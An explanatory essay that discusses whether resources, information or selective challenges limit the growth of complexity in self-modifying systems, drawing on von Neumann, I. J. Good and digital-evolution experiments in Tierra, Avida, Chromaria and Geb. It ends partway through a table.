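# What a self-modifying system needs from its environment to keep growing in complexity, and whether resources are the limit

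## What the question asks and how to recognise a binding constraint

A self-modifying system is a system, or a line of descendants, whose own activity changes the code, weights or procedures that determine its later activity. Bacteria fit the definition, since each generation passes on a slightly altered genome. So does a language model that trains on text it wrote, and so does an AI company whose current models help to build the next one. People have long asked what such a system needs from its surroundings to keep growing more complex, and the answer has practical consequences. More chips will bring more growth if computing power, energy and money are the limit, but they may change very little if something else runs out first.

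### Two early statements of the problem

The mathematician John von Neumann raised the problem in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine that builds another machine must hold a full description of it, plus instructions for building it, so the builder should be the more complicated of the two, and complexity should fall with every generation. Yet living things descend from far simpler ancestors. Von Neumann resolved the contradiction by proposing a threshold number of parts, below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself and above which it can build machines at least as complex as itself. He did not know where the threshold lay but guessed it was in the millions.

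Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, describes von Neumann's design, which has four machines and a stored description of all four. Machine A reads a description and builds whatever it specifies. Machine B copies the description without interpreting it. Machine C manages A and B, and machine D does any work that reproduction does not require. If a copying error alters the part of the description that specifies D, the offspring has a different D and passes the change on to its own offspring, while A, B and C work as before. Damage to the machine itself is not heritable. Von Neumann wanted the minimum equipment for inherited variation. Rocha stresses that copying alone was not the aim, since growing crystals can do that. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann saw inherited variation as a route to automata that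 could solve real problems.

The threshold establishes that complexity can grow but doesn't explain what makes it grow. Von Neumann imagined his machine floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts, which sets aside the question of whether resources limit growth. Nothing in the design favours a better D over a worse one, so that preference has to come from outside.

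The second statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

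People usually quote Good's argument without the surrounding pages, which describe much of what the machine would need. Good priced a simulated brain at a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would invest more than about a hundred million pounds before seeing it work. He expected the machine to improve itself partly "by acquiring new equipment". He also expected it to need an instructor, who would teach it by positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child. But he left money, equipment and teaching out of the step from "better machines" to "explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later recast Good's claim as a question about growth rates, asking how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its improved ability to improve itself.

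### What changes and what stays fixed

Self-modifying systems differ in what they modify. In life on Earth and in digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with errors, the lineage changes. When a game-playing program learns from matches against itself, or a language model is trained on its own output, the weights change (the numbers in a neural network that determine what it does). A coding agent can rewrite the program that runs it. In a frontier AI laboratory, the research process changes because AI takes over part of the work of making AI, and the surrounding economy supplies the laboratory with chips, power and money.

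None of these systems modifies everything about itself. Kampis, in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, gives the example of a program in LISP, a language that lets a program rewrite its own text while it runs. The interpreter that turns this text into machine instructions doesn't change. A program might also rewrite the interpreter and then the operating system, but the processor chip would still work as it was built. Kampis also discusses Nomic, a game in which every move proposes a change to a rule, including the rules about changing rules. The proposals and votes still come from players, who are not part of the rule set. The level that stays fixed in a self-modifying system belongs to its environment, so it is worth identifying.

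Self-modification does not imply improvement either. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that gets better at getting better, and considers it unproven that such software is even possible. The definition of self-modification used here is much weaker, so a lineage that decays with every generation still qualifies.

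### Three measures of complexity

Complexity here means how much distinct working structure a system has. Researchers measure it in at least three ways, and a system can grow by one measure while staying the same by another.

One measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million characters of "ababab" have a very low value because one line of code prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a value close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. The measure is a poor guide to working structure because noise scores highest, and no general procedure can calculate it. It is useful in proofs, such as the one that limits how much a program can add to its own shortest description without outside input.

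Biologists more often count parts, or types of parts. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, call this the most common definition in empirical work. A backbone with 7 neck, 12 chest and 5 lower-back vertebrae has 24 parts of three types. The two counts can grow at very different rates. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* compares species from 14 independent origins of multicellular life and finds that the number of cell types rises only as the 0.11 power of the number of cells. At that rate, an organism with a thousand times as many cells has about twice as many cell types. Parameter counts and genome lengths measure size, so an increase in either does not by itself show growth in complexity.

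Counting parts also ignores whether the parts do anything, so a box of assorted scrap metal would rate as fairly complex. The biologist Daniel McShea deliberately defined complexity without reference to function. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* therefore adds a separate measure of "organization" to capture how far the parts of a backbone form an ordered whole.

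The remaining measure builds function in. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, define the complexity of a genome as the information it stores about its environment. They estimate it by looking at how much each site in the genome varies across a population that has had time to adapt. If every change at a site ruins the organism, all survivors carry the same letter there, and the site holds the maximum amount of information. If all four DNA letters are equally common, the site holds none. Written out, the complexity is

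C = ℓ − Σ H(i)

where ℓ is the number of sites and H(i) is the entropy of site i, a measure of its variability that runs from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (all four equally likely). A genome of 100 sites in which 60 never vary and 40 vary freely has a complexity of 60. A site split evenly between two letters counts as half.

On this definition, a system's complexity depends on where it is. Adami and colleagues give the example of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like illness. Its complexity is a little under a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it cannot survive there. The formula treats sites as independent when they often are not, and *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) points out that Adami's underlying concept may also count information with no bearing on survival,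 such as the pattern of mutations that prevails in a given environment. Still, this measure comes closest of the three to "working structure", and it makes the role of the environment explicit.

### Capability is something else

Forecasts about AI usually track capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, and rarely track any of this. For example, the research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model ranks higher if it does well on harder tests. The calculation uses no information about what is inside the model.

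A system can become more capable without becoming more complex. A programmer who deletes half of a tangled program and makes it faster has raised its capability and lowered its complexity. An old codebase that gathers special cases nobody uses becomes more complex without becoming more capable. Capability and complexity often rise together, but this needs to be checked in each case.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of capability has units of equal size. He compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. An upward bend in a capability curve may therefore come partly from the scale, which makes it harder to tell from benchmark scores alone whether progress is speeding up.

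### What an environment can supply

Everything outside the system that affects its growth counts as environment, and it can supply four things.

Resources are inputs that the system uses up or has to ration: computing power, memory, energy, materials, money. Information is whatever the system does not already contain and could use, such as text written by people or the result of an experiment. Challenges that select are the rivals, problems, tests and judges that make some variants persist and others disappear. Room for larger designs is the system's capacity to represent designs bigger than the ones it has. If the genome of a digital organism is fixed at five binary digits, only 32 genomes are possible, however much computing power or competition there is.

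The boundary between information and challenges is blurry. An exam is a challenge, but a student who finds out which answers were wrong also learns something about the subject. Adami and colleagues describe evolution this way, as a series of random measurements on the environment, with selection keeping only the informative ones.

Adaptation can create new challenges, so they need not come from a fixed list. Kampis asks why evolution does not stop once organisms have adapted, a question he traces back to Darwin. He favours the answer that each solution creates a new task. Each species is part of its neighbours' environment, so when one adapts, that environment gets worse and the neighbours must adapt in turn or die out. Biologists call this idea the Red Queen.

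A challenge is also of little use without a way to score the result. Yampolskiy sees this as a serious obstacle for self-improving software. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, it is unclear which one is the improvement. A system trying to become more intelligent would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he describes as an unsolved problem. The evaluator is the test, rule or judge that scores the results, and it can be the scarcest thing an environment provides.

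### The test for a binding constraint

The binding constraint is the input that would raise growth most if it alone were increased. Suppose growth depends on only two inputs, compute and challenges, and both are at 10. The effect of doubling compute alone depends on how the two combine.

If growth equals the smaller of the two numbers, it stays at 10 because the extra compute has nothing to work on. If growth equals the square root of their product, it rises from 10 to the square root of 200, about 14.1, a gain of 41 percent. If growth equals their average, it rises from 10 to 15.

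| How the inputs combine | Compute 10, challenges 10 | Compute 20, challenges 10 | Compute 40, challenges 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Square root of the product | 10 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 15 | 25 |

Economists call inputs complements when more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other (the top row), and substitutes when it can (the bottom row). The square root lies in between. Compute can stand in for missing challenges, but less and less effectively, since doubling growth without adding challenges takes four times the compute. A more general formula covers all three rows and everything between them, and the argument over compute and labour in AI research depends on the value of one number in it.

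When inputs are complements, the binding constraint can also change. If compute is at 10 and challenges are at 15, compute binds, and adding more of it raises growth until it reaches 15. After that, adding more compute has no effect. Someone who observed the system only before that point would have good evidence for concluding that compute was what mattered.

An input can be necessary for growth without being the binding constraint. Cutting the power to a data centre stops all growth inside it, but that does not show that more power would speed growth up. Historical trends can also mislead, because when compute, data and staff all rise together, growth will correlate with each of them, whichever one was holding it back. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that raise one input and hold the rest fixed. Such experiments are easy to run on digital organisms, very expensive for AI laboratories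 and mostly impossible for the history of life.

### Three answers in dispute

The first answer is that resources are the limit. Yampolskiy collects several arguments for this. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can perform. He argues that for some classes of problem, exact solutions will stay out of reach and better approximations will have to come from more hardware, not more intelligence. He also reports a suggestion by the writer J. Storrs Hall that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to work on itself directly. If resources are the limit, growth should follow the supply of chips, power and money fairly closely.

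Others hold that the binding constraint is the information and challenges that the environment provides. Kampis's account of evolution suggests that a system that has met all the demands on it is under no pressure to become more complex, however much spare compute it has. On this view, extra resources help only if they also bring new information, harder problems or a better evaluator.

Growth may also slow without any particular input running short, because the easy improvements are made first and new ideas get harder to find. Yampolskiy wonders whether a beginner might improve faster than an advanced system because it has more easy improvements left to make. He also notes that Yudkowsky considered the case in which returns are only logarithmic. Raising effort from 10 units to 100 would then produce the same improvement as raising it from 100 to 1,000. In the table, every entry would shrink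 over time, so inputs that once produced growth of 10 would later produce 5.

All three answers predict that growth can slow, so a slowdown alone doesn't show which is right. They differ on what would restore growth. Adding only compute works if resources are the limit, but does little if challenges are. If ideas are getting harder to find, even doubling every input helps only temporarily.

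## Digital organisms in Tierra, Avida and Chromaria

Digital organisms are the easiest way to test what limits growth in complexity, because a researcher can rerun evolution from the same ancestor as often as computing time permits. Tierra, Avida and Chromaria are worlds built for such organisms, and they differ mainly in what an organism has to do to reproduce. Complexity in Tierra and Avida here means the number of instructions that affect what a program does. Chromaria's designers measured the variety of behaviour instead.

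### Tierra

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1992) described a world in which processor time serves as energy and memory as space. Its ancestral organism is a program of 80 machine instructions that can only copy itself. The program finds its beginning and end, subtracts their addresses to get its length, reserves a free block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a new organism. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions, so a few hundred organisms fill it.

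Tierra's operating system gives each organism a short slice of processor time in turn. Once memory is 80 percent full, the system starts deleting organisms, usually the oldest, although those that make many errors go sooner. It also flips bits at random, so some copies differ from their parent. Ray wrote no rule for scoring the organisms, so the only selection is that those leaving more copies before their deletion become more common.

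Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which a program jumps to the nearest matching pattern instead of to a numbered address. This made mutation survivable, and it also made parasites possible. One pattern in the ancestor marks the start of its copying routine, and a single flipped bit can turn it into the pattern that marks the end of the program. An organism with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierra allows programs to execute their neighbours' code, though not to overwrite it, so the parasite finds the missing pattern in a neighbouring program and runs that program's copying routine.

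An arms race followed. Organisms of 79 instructions evolved that resisted the parasites, and then parasites of 51 instructions evolved that could evade the resistance. Other organisms evolved a way to capture a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Some of the organisms that took over next could reproduce only in groups, and cheats of 27 instructions invaded the groups. All this took about a billion executed instructions, and Ray had programmed none of it. He concluded that the organisms had become part of one another's environment, which could in principle drive a continuing rise in complexity. In a separate trial with mutation switched off, he started with a community of organisms of 20 different sizes, and only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite to the same starting community, 16 remained,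 counting the parasite.

Most of the measurable progress, however, was towards smaller programs. When Ray gave every organism an equal slice of processor time, shorter programs won because they copied themselves sooner. The best had 22 instructions and reproduced in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor. The programs then stopped improving. Some runs stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, even though a 22-instruction program was possible, and Ray reports that much longer runs did not get them past their limit. A lack of processor time therefore does not explain why those runs got stuck.

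The organisms mostly just shrank, but one run produced an exception. After 15 billion instructions, it contained a 36-instruction organism that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, where the ancestor copied one. Programmers call this "unrolling the loop". Ray counted it as a gain in complexity because the organism used a more intricate method yet was less than half the ancestor's length.

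Ray could also make organisms longer by changing how he allocated processor time. When he gave time in proportion to length, so that size carried no penalty, populations stayed near 80 instructions for a long period and then jumped to between 400 and 800 within a million or two executed instructions. When he favoured large organisms, they usually grew to the upper hundreds and levelled off, although in one run they passed 23,000. He did not measure how much of the extra length was functional.

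### What Standish measured

Russell Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, did measure it. His definition counts how many different programs would behave in the same way:

C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

Here ℓ is the length of the program and ω is the number of programs of that length that behave identically. The base is 32 because Tierra has 32 instructions. Suppose 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without changing its behaviour. There are then 32²⁰ equivalent programs, and the complexity is 80 − 20 = 60. Adami, Ofria and Collier applied a similar measure to genomes, which works site by site and is quicker to calculate.

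It is hard to tell whether two Tierran programs behave identically, because they interact. Standish took organisms from a long run, pitted them against each other in pairs, and grouped those that produced the same outcomes, which left 26 types. Estimating their complexities took about eight years of processor time, spread over a parallel machine.

Standish's run lasted six billion instructions, with processor time shared in proportion to organism length. Organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion, but their complexity did not grow. The original 80-instruction program scored about 70 for complexity, higher than any of the other 25 types. A 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through the run scored about 34. The longer organisms were mostly padding. Standish had only one run, which he did not consider especially long, and he allowed that real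 complexity might take much longer to build up in the padding.

Ray's own answer was to run a version of Tierra on the internet, which gave it more room. According to Standish, he also planned to use the network's existing complexity to set off a digital "Cambrian explosion", named after the period when most of the major animal groups appeared in the fossil record. Networked Tierra's one real advance was that its multicellular organisms, programs made of several cooperating parts, stayed multicellular under mutation. But Ray's team did not get the growth in complexity they wanted. Because the network changed both the size and the richness of the world, the result does not separate their effects, but it counts against the idea that a large and varied environment is enough.

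In *Open-Ended Evolution*, their report on a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) write that Tierra runs usually ended in a state where new variants still appeared but made no difference to survival.

### Avida and the hardest function

Avida, which Tierra inspired, adds tasks. An organism gets extra processor time if it performs a logic function on numbers it reads from its environment. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to test whether evolution can build something complicated without rewards for the intermediate steps.

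Every population began with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen of these instructions were needed for copying and the other 35 were blanks. The language had 26 instructions, and the only logic operation among them was NAND, which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. An organism could build every other function by combining NANDs. The hardest of the nine functions on offer was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. It takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

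The rewards doubled with each additional NAND that a function required, so the easiest functions multiplied an organism's processor time by 2 and EQU multiplied it by 32. An organism earned a reward only if all 32 bits were right, and it could collect each reward only once in its life. The evaluator therefore needed little computation, was exact and was hard to exploit. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward and kept everything else the same.

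| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had the same resources as those rewarded for all nine functions. Each population held 3,600 organisms and ran for 100,000 time units, with an average of 30 instructions executed per organism in each unit, or about 10.8 billion instructions in total. The EQU-only populations tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes, against 12.2 million in the others, because their genomes stayed shorter and their generations were faster. Despite testing about three-quarters more genomes, none of them evolved EQU.

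One successful population, in which Lenski and colleagues reconstructed every step from the ancestor, shows why. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in an organism with 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function, and 22 of the 35 were also in use for simpler functions. Selection had kept these 22 in the population because the simpler functions were already rewarded, so the last mutation only had to connect them. In all 23 successful populations, the immediate parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions. None of the eight was indispensable, since each was missing from at least one of these parents.

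In the reconstructed population, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU disabled NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried that genome. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the organism that performed EQU, the organism lost that ability, so the mutation had been a necessary step.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions on which EQU could build. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediate stages. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but the main result for the question of what an environment must supply is that adding easier challenges, with compute fixed, raised the success rate from zero to nearly half.

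The experiment leaves open whether more compute could have found EQU without intermediate rewards. Zero successes in 50 runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, and a far larger search might have succeeded by chance. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestral length, so replacing a few intermediate rewards with undirected search would take a great deal of compute.

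### How much there is to learn from a fixed environment

Adami measures a genome's complexity by the information it stores about its environment, which in Avida consists of the rules for copying and a list of nine rewarded functions. Once a lineage performs all nine and copies itself as efficiently as the rules allow, its genome holds all the useful information there is, and on this view its complexity can rise no further while the environment stays fixed. Extra processor time may get a population to that limit sooner, but it does not raise the limit. For complexity to keep rising, either someone has to add tasks or the organisms have to become part of one another's environment.

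According to Standish, Adami's group made the environment more complex by specifying a series of operations for the organisms to attempt, and the organisms' complexity increased over time. Standish found no increase in Tierra, which had no such series of operations.

However, organisms may take a long time to exhaust what a fixed environment offers. Taylor and colleagues report early results from Avida's default environment in which fitness kept rising without levelling off. Fitness can rise because organisms copy themselves faster, so this is not evidence that complexity was rising too.

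Nathaniel Virgo went further at the York workshop, arguing that evolution might continue indefinitely without changing environments or rival species, provided there were enough possible designs, fitter designs tended to be more complex, and small changes could lead from one to the next. If he is right, larger search spaces, larger populations and more computer time might be much of what continued evolution needs. A fixed environment can still be complex, but Avida rewards only nine functions.

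### Chromaria

A longer list would still come from a person, and Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, doubted that any designer could write one that never ran out. They proposed four conditions that they believe every open-ended system must meet:

1. An individual must meet some non-trivial minimum requirement before it can reproduce. On Earth, it has to grow and maintain a working reproductive system.
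2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways to meet that requirement. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may limit how large and complex they can become.

Soros and Stanley deliberately leave fitness off the list. They argue that nobody can know in advance which discoveries will lead to others, so ranking individuals risks discarding useful ones. A minimum requirement only keeps the population from becoming trivial.

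Chromaria was built to test these ideas in a world quite unlike Earth. Its organisms, called Chromarians, are coloured shapes that start life at the centre of a flat world and steer with a neural network of up to 30,448 connections. Each gets one attempt to "plant" itself, and succeeds only where the surrounding colours closely match its own. A successful Chromarian joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns to reproduce, so there is no direct competition. At the start, only the coloured border of the world offers a suitable place to plant, but the body of each successful Chromarian stays where it planted and adds colours that later organisms can match.

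The experiment removed the second condition in a control version, where Chromarians could not see one another and so newcomers could use only the original scenery, not the bodies already planted. Soros and Stanley ran each version ten times, five in each of two differently coloured worlds, and stopped every run after 50,000 reproductions. In all the normal runs, the population spread inwards from the border and took on new colours. In one of the two worlds, mostly black organisms, absent at the start, tended to form a ring around the centre. None of the control runs developed this way.

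Soros and Stanley also measured how much the organisms' paths varied. In one world, the average variance in position was 1,273 in the normal runs and 380 in the controls. In the other, it was 1,579 and 625. These figures are weaker evidence than the pictures, because organisms that can plant only near the border will almost inevitably follow a narrower range of paths. The figures also measure variety rather than complexity, and 50,000 reproductions is a short history. The comparison does show that the same number of reproduction attempts produced very different results depending on whether organisms could create openings for each other.

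*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) describes a further study of Chromaria in which Soros removed the minimum requirement, the creation of new opportunities and the organisms' control over their own interactions. All three proved necessary for continued change and novelty. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) reports that evolution is also sensitive to how strict the minimum requirement is. This is easy to overlook in worlds like Tierra, where nobody sets the requirement explicitly.

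It is less clear whether the same conditions explain stagnation in other systems. Avida does not meet the second condition, because its list of rewards is fixed. Tierra is harder to explain, because its organisms, especially the parasites, did create opportunities for each other, and its genomes could grow longer. Something else must have been missing, and the range of possible interactions may have been too narrow.

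### Where resources appear among the requirements

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that protecting each program's memory from its neighbours in Tierra kept organisms alive long enough to evolve but left them relatively isolated, with fewer ways to affect one another. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) combines interaction with Avida-style tasks. Its self-replicating programs must earn energy by solving problems together, and they evolve stable strategies that do not destroy their partners.

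Taylor lists five requirements. Individuals must reproduce robustly. The medium they live in must allow a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions. Parents must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves, a problem von Neumann solved in theory. Mutations must often lead to other workable designs, or evolution gets stuck, as Ray's organisms did at 27 and 30 instructions. Finally, something must keep driving the population to change. Taylor considers these five both necessary and sufficient, whereas Soros and Stanley leave open whether their four are sufficient.

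The two lists overlap a good deal. Both include room for larger designs and organisms that change conditions for others. Taylor pays more attention to what the medium is made of. He points out that Avida and similar systems mostly evolve information processing, while some of the most remarkable steps in the history of life were new senses and new ways of acting on the physical world. A digital organism cannot evolve a new sense if the simulation contains nothing more to detect.

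Neither list includes abundant processor time, memory or energy as a requirement in its own right. Soros and Stanley include resources among the prerequisites for any evolution, in the form of a world large enough to evaluate every individual. They also remark that time is probably not the only thing artificial worlds lack. Taylor lists limited resources under the drive for continued change, because competition for scarce matter, energy or space puts organisms under selection pressure. But Taylor argues that a constant shortage is not enough to keep evolution going, because the pressures have to keep changing, and in nature other evolving organisms change them.

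These lists are hypotheses, supported largely by observations of small simulated worlds that stagnated. Only a few of the nine items have been tested in controlled experiments. Channon, Bedau and colleagues reviewed four workshops on open-ended evolution and found considerable agreement about what it looks like, but less about what produces it.

### Were these worlds just too small?

A sceptic could object that these systems had too little space and time, since life on Earth had an ocean and billions of years, while Tierra had 60,000 instructions of memory. Some participants at the York workshop took this view. They proposed that researchers assume by default that an artificial world is open-ended and needs only more time and a larger environment, until someone finds a specific reason why it isn't. Others thought that essential conditions were missing.

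The experiments above answer part of the objection, because in each case something other than running time made the difference. Ray's shrinking programs stayed stuck when he ran them for longer, the EQU-only populations in Avida searched more genomes than the successful ones, and the Chromaria controls had as many reproductions as the normal runs. But none of these experiments made a world a thousand times larger, and a constraint that is invisible in a small world might appear in a large one.

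At York, Steen Rasmussen described a similar need for a richer environment in simulations of protocells, which are minimal self-reproducing molecular machines. Without one, evolution only tuned the rate of metabolism. He also warned that adding ingredients without a plan was likely to produce "black tar".

Part of the difficulty is that "stagnation" covers several different failures. Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria, in *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, proposed measuring the obstacles to continued innovation separately. Emily Dolson presented their list at York, in the form of four things a system might be unable to keep doing:

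- change, meaning that the make-up of the population goes on shifting;
- novelty, meaning that strategies appear that the population has never had before;
- complexity, meaning that the most complex individual becomes more complex;
- ecology, meaning that the population supports more and more meaningfully different ways of life.

Complexity and ecology cannot keep growing without novelty, and novelty requires change. A population that has stopped changing needs a different remedy from one that keeps changing without getting more complex. The latter problem occurred in Standish's run of Tierra, where new types kept appearing for billions of instructions while complexity stayed flat or fell.

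A system can succeed on one measure of open-endedness without succeeding on all of them. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) report that their Tree of Life Simulation can accumulate evolutionary activity without limit. Evolutionary activity statistics track how long components, here genes, persist and spread, but they do not directly measure how complex the organisms become.

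*The MODES Toolbox* turned the four obstacles into quantities that a researcher can calculate while a simulation runs. Dolson and her co-authors regard open-endedness as a matter of degree, and they suggest that artificial worlds may fall short because memory is limited, time is limited, or researchers don't sufficiently understand which components are necessary. Measuring the four quantities separately makes these explanations testable, because a researcher can increase only the memory, or add only a new kind of interaction, and see which quantities change.

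The computer scientist David Ackley supplied the standard for judging the result. He calls a system indefinitely scalable if, each time growth reaches a ceiling, raising a physical limit such as memory or population size allows it to reach a higher ceiling, without end. A finite number of experiments cannot prove that this continues forever, but testing larger and larger worlds can show whether the ceiling rises at all. Alastair Channon has done this in Geb, a world whose organisms evolve neural networks and fight each other.

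## Geb, where population and organism size were scaled up

Channon raised Geb's limits on population and organism size, first separately and then together, to see whether its organisms would become more complex. Geb already met a condition suggested by the earlier worlds, because its organisms make up almost all of one another's environment. The remaining question was how much complexity extra room would add.

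### How Geb works

*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) gives the full design. The world is a grid, originally 20 squares by 20, whose opposite edges join up. Each square holds at most one agent, so the population of the original grid cannot exceed 400. A neural network controls each agent, which can mate with or kill the agent in front of it, turn left, turn right, or move forward. There is no food and no score. An agent senses only its neighbours, through inputs from their networks. Whether it leaves offspring depends on its encounters with them, and what works changes as the population evolves.

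The genome is a string of bits that starts as a single 0, and its length can change by one bit at each mating. Geb searches the string for rules for growing the agent's neural network. Each rule applies to neurons whose label begins with a particular pattern, and can relabel the neuron, remove it, or add a second one with specified links. Most of the rules in a long genome would never apply to any neuron, so Geb discards them at birth, and the rest are the agent's active genes.

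In every run, agents of the first dominant species turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. They kept each other spinning because each took its neighbours' activity as input. Later, "rebels" evolved that turned to face a circling agent and held their direction while attacking it. The population kept changing after that, but Channon could no longer work out what the agents were doing, so he used statistics instead.

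### The activity test and its weaknesses

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised a test for unbounded evolution that needs only a record of which components existed when. The components can be genes, organisms or species, and in Geb they are essentially the active genes. Each component has a counter that rises by one for every time step in which it exists. The system's total activity is the sum of the counters of all components still present. Useful genes should persist and build up high counts, while useless ones should soon disappear. A system passes if total activity keeps growing and new components keep reaching a significant count.

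Useless genes sometimes survive by luck, so the test also requires a "shadow" run. Whenever an agent is born or dies in the real run, the same happens in the shadow run, but the parents and the agents that die are chosen at random. If genes persist more in the real run than in the shadow run, that is evidence of selection.

The fossil record had passed this test, and several artificial worlds had failed it. Channon, in *Passing the ALife test* (2001), reported that Geb was the first artificial system to pass, but he found two faults in the test. The shadow population drifts away from the real one over millions of time steps, which makes the comparison less meaningful. The test also used mean activity, which a single gene that never dies can keep raising indefinitely. When Channon used the median instead, the gap between Geb and its shadow seemed to level off. He called the results encouraging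 but not conclusive.

Channon's revised test resets the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps, subtracts random persistence gene by gene, and requires the median to keep rising. Geb passed in 15 of 20 runs. In three others the population effectively died out, and in two the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small population. Channon (2024) reports in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* that Adam Stout and Lee Spector then tried and failed to pass the test with deliberately unlifelike systems, including populations under random drift.

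In the Tree of Life Simulation, de Pinho and Sinapayen found apparently unbounded total activity in 8 of 20 runs, but none of the 20 passed once they had subtracted the shadow to correct for luck. They judged the curves by eye. They also point out that researchers must choose the components in advance, so the statistics miss any new kind of component that evolves. This limitation also applies to Geb.

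Even a valid pass on the test would not have shown that Geb's agents were becoming more complex. Each agent could have at most 20 neurons, which limited how many genes it could use. Activity rose because genes lasted longer.

### Raising the limits separately and together

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon measured complexity directly, as the number of different genes active in an agent's neural development, and recorded the highest value in the population. This measure counts types of parts and leaves out unused genes, but it does not show how much each active gene contributes.

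Two settings limit this number. The world's side length limits the population, and a cap limits the neurons in each agent. Channon used side lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80 and caps of 20, 40, 80 and 160 neurons. He ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times and averaged the results between time steps two million and three million. Some runs took years and involved billions of births.

Complexity levelled off when he raised only the neuron cap or only the world length. When he raised both, complexity kept rising across the whole range, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the scale.

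The simplest function that behaves like this is the smaller of two numbers, which was also the strictest case of complementary inputs in the first section. Channon used a smooth version called softmin:

softmin(x, y) = −log(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ)

Here x is the logarithm of the world length L, and y is the logarithm of the neuron cap M. Substituting these gives log(LM / (L + M)), which depends only on the fraction inside the brackets. If both limits are 20, the fraction equals 10. Raising the neuron cap to 160 increases it to 17.8. Removing the cap entirely while keeping the world length at 20 would increase it only to 20, the same as doubling both limits to 40. This equivalence is approximate because Channon fitted slightly different versions of the function to the separate experiments, but the curves matched his data closely.

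The separate experiments also served as controls for two other explanations. Raising the neuron cap alone did not keep increasing the count, though it should have if agents were just accumulating useless genes through random drift. Raising the world length alone was not enough either, though it should have been if a larger population just had a higher maximum by chance, the way the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village.

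These controls rule out each explanation alone, but not quite the two combined. If gene counts varied at random, a larger population would contain rarer extremes, but only if the neuron cap left room for them. Raising both limits could then produce a rising curve without any selection for complexity. Running the random shadow at every scale would test this.

### What logarithmic growth costs

In 2024 Channon gave the fitted line for worlds in which the neuron cap is twice the world length:

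C = 10.17 + 1.87 log₂(s)

C is the highest number of active genes, and s is the scale, with s = 1 for a world length of 10 and a cap of 20 neurons. The table applies the formula to the sizes he ran and to his thought experiment in which both limits are a million times higher. The fourth column is the maximum population times the neuron cap, a rough guide to how much computation the simulation needs.

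| World length | Maximum population | Neurons per agent | Neurons in a full world | Active genes on the fitted line |
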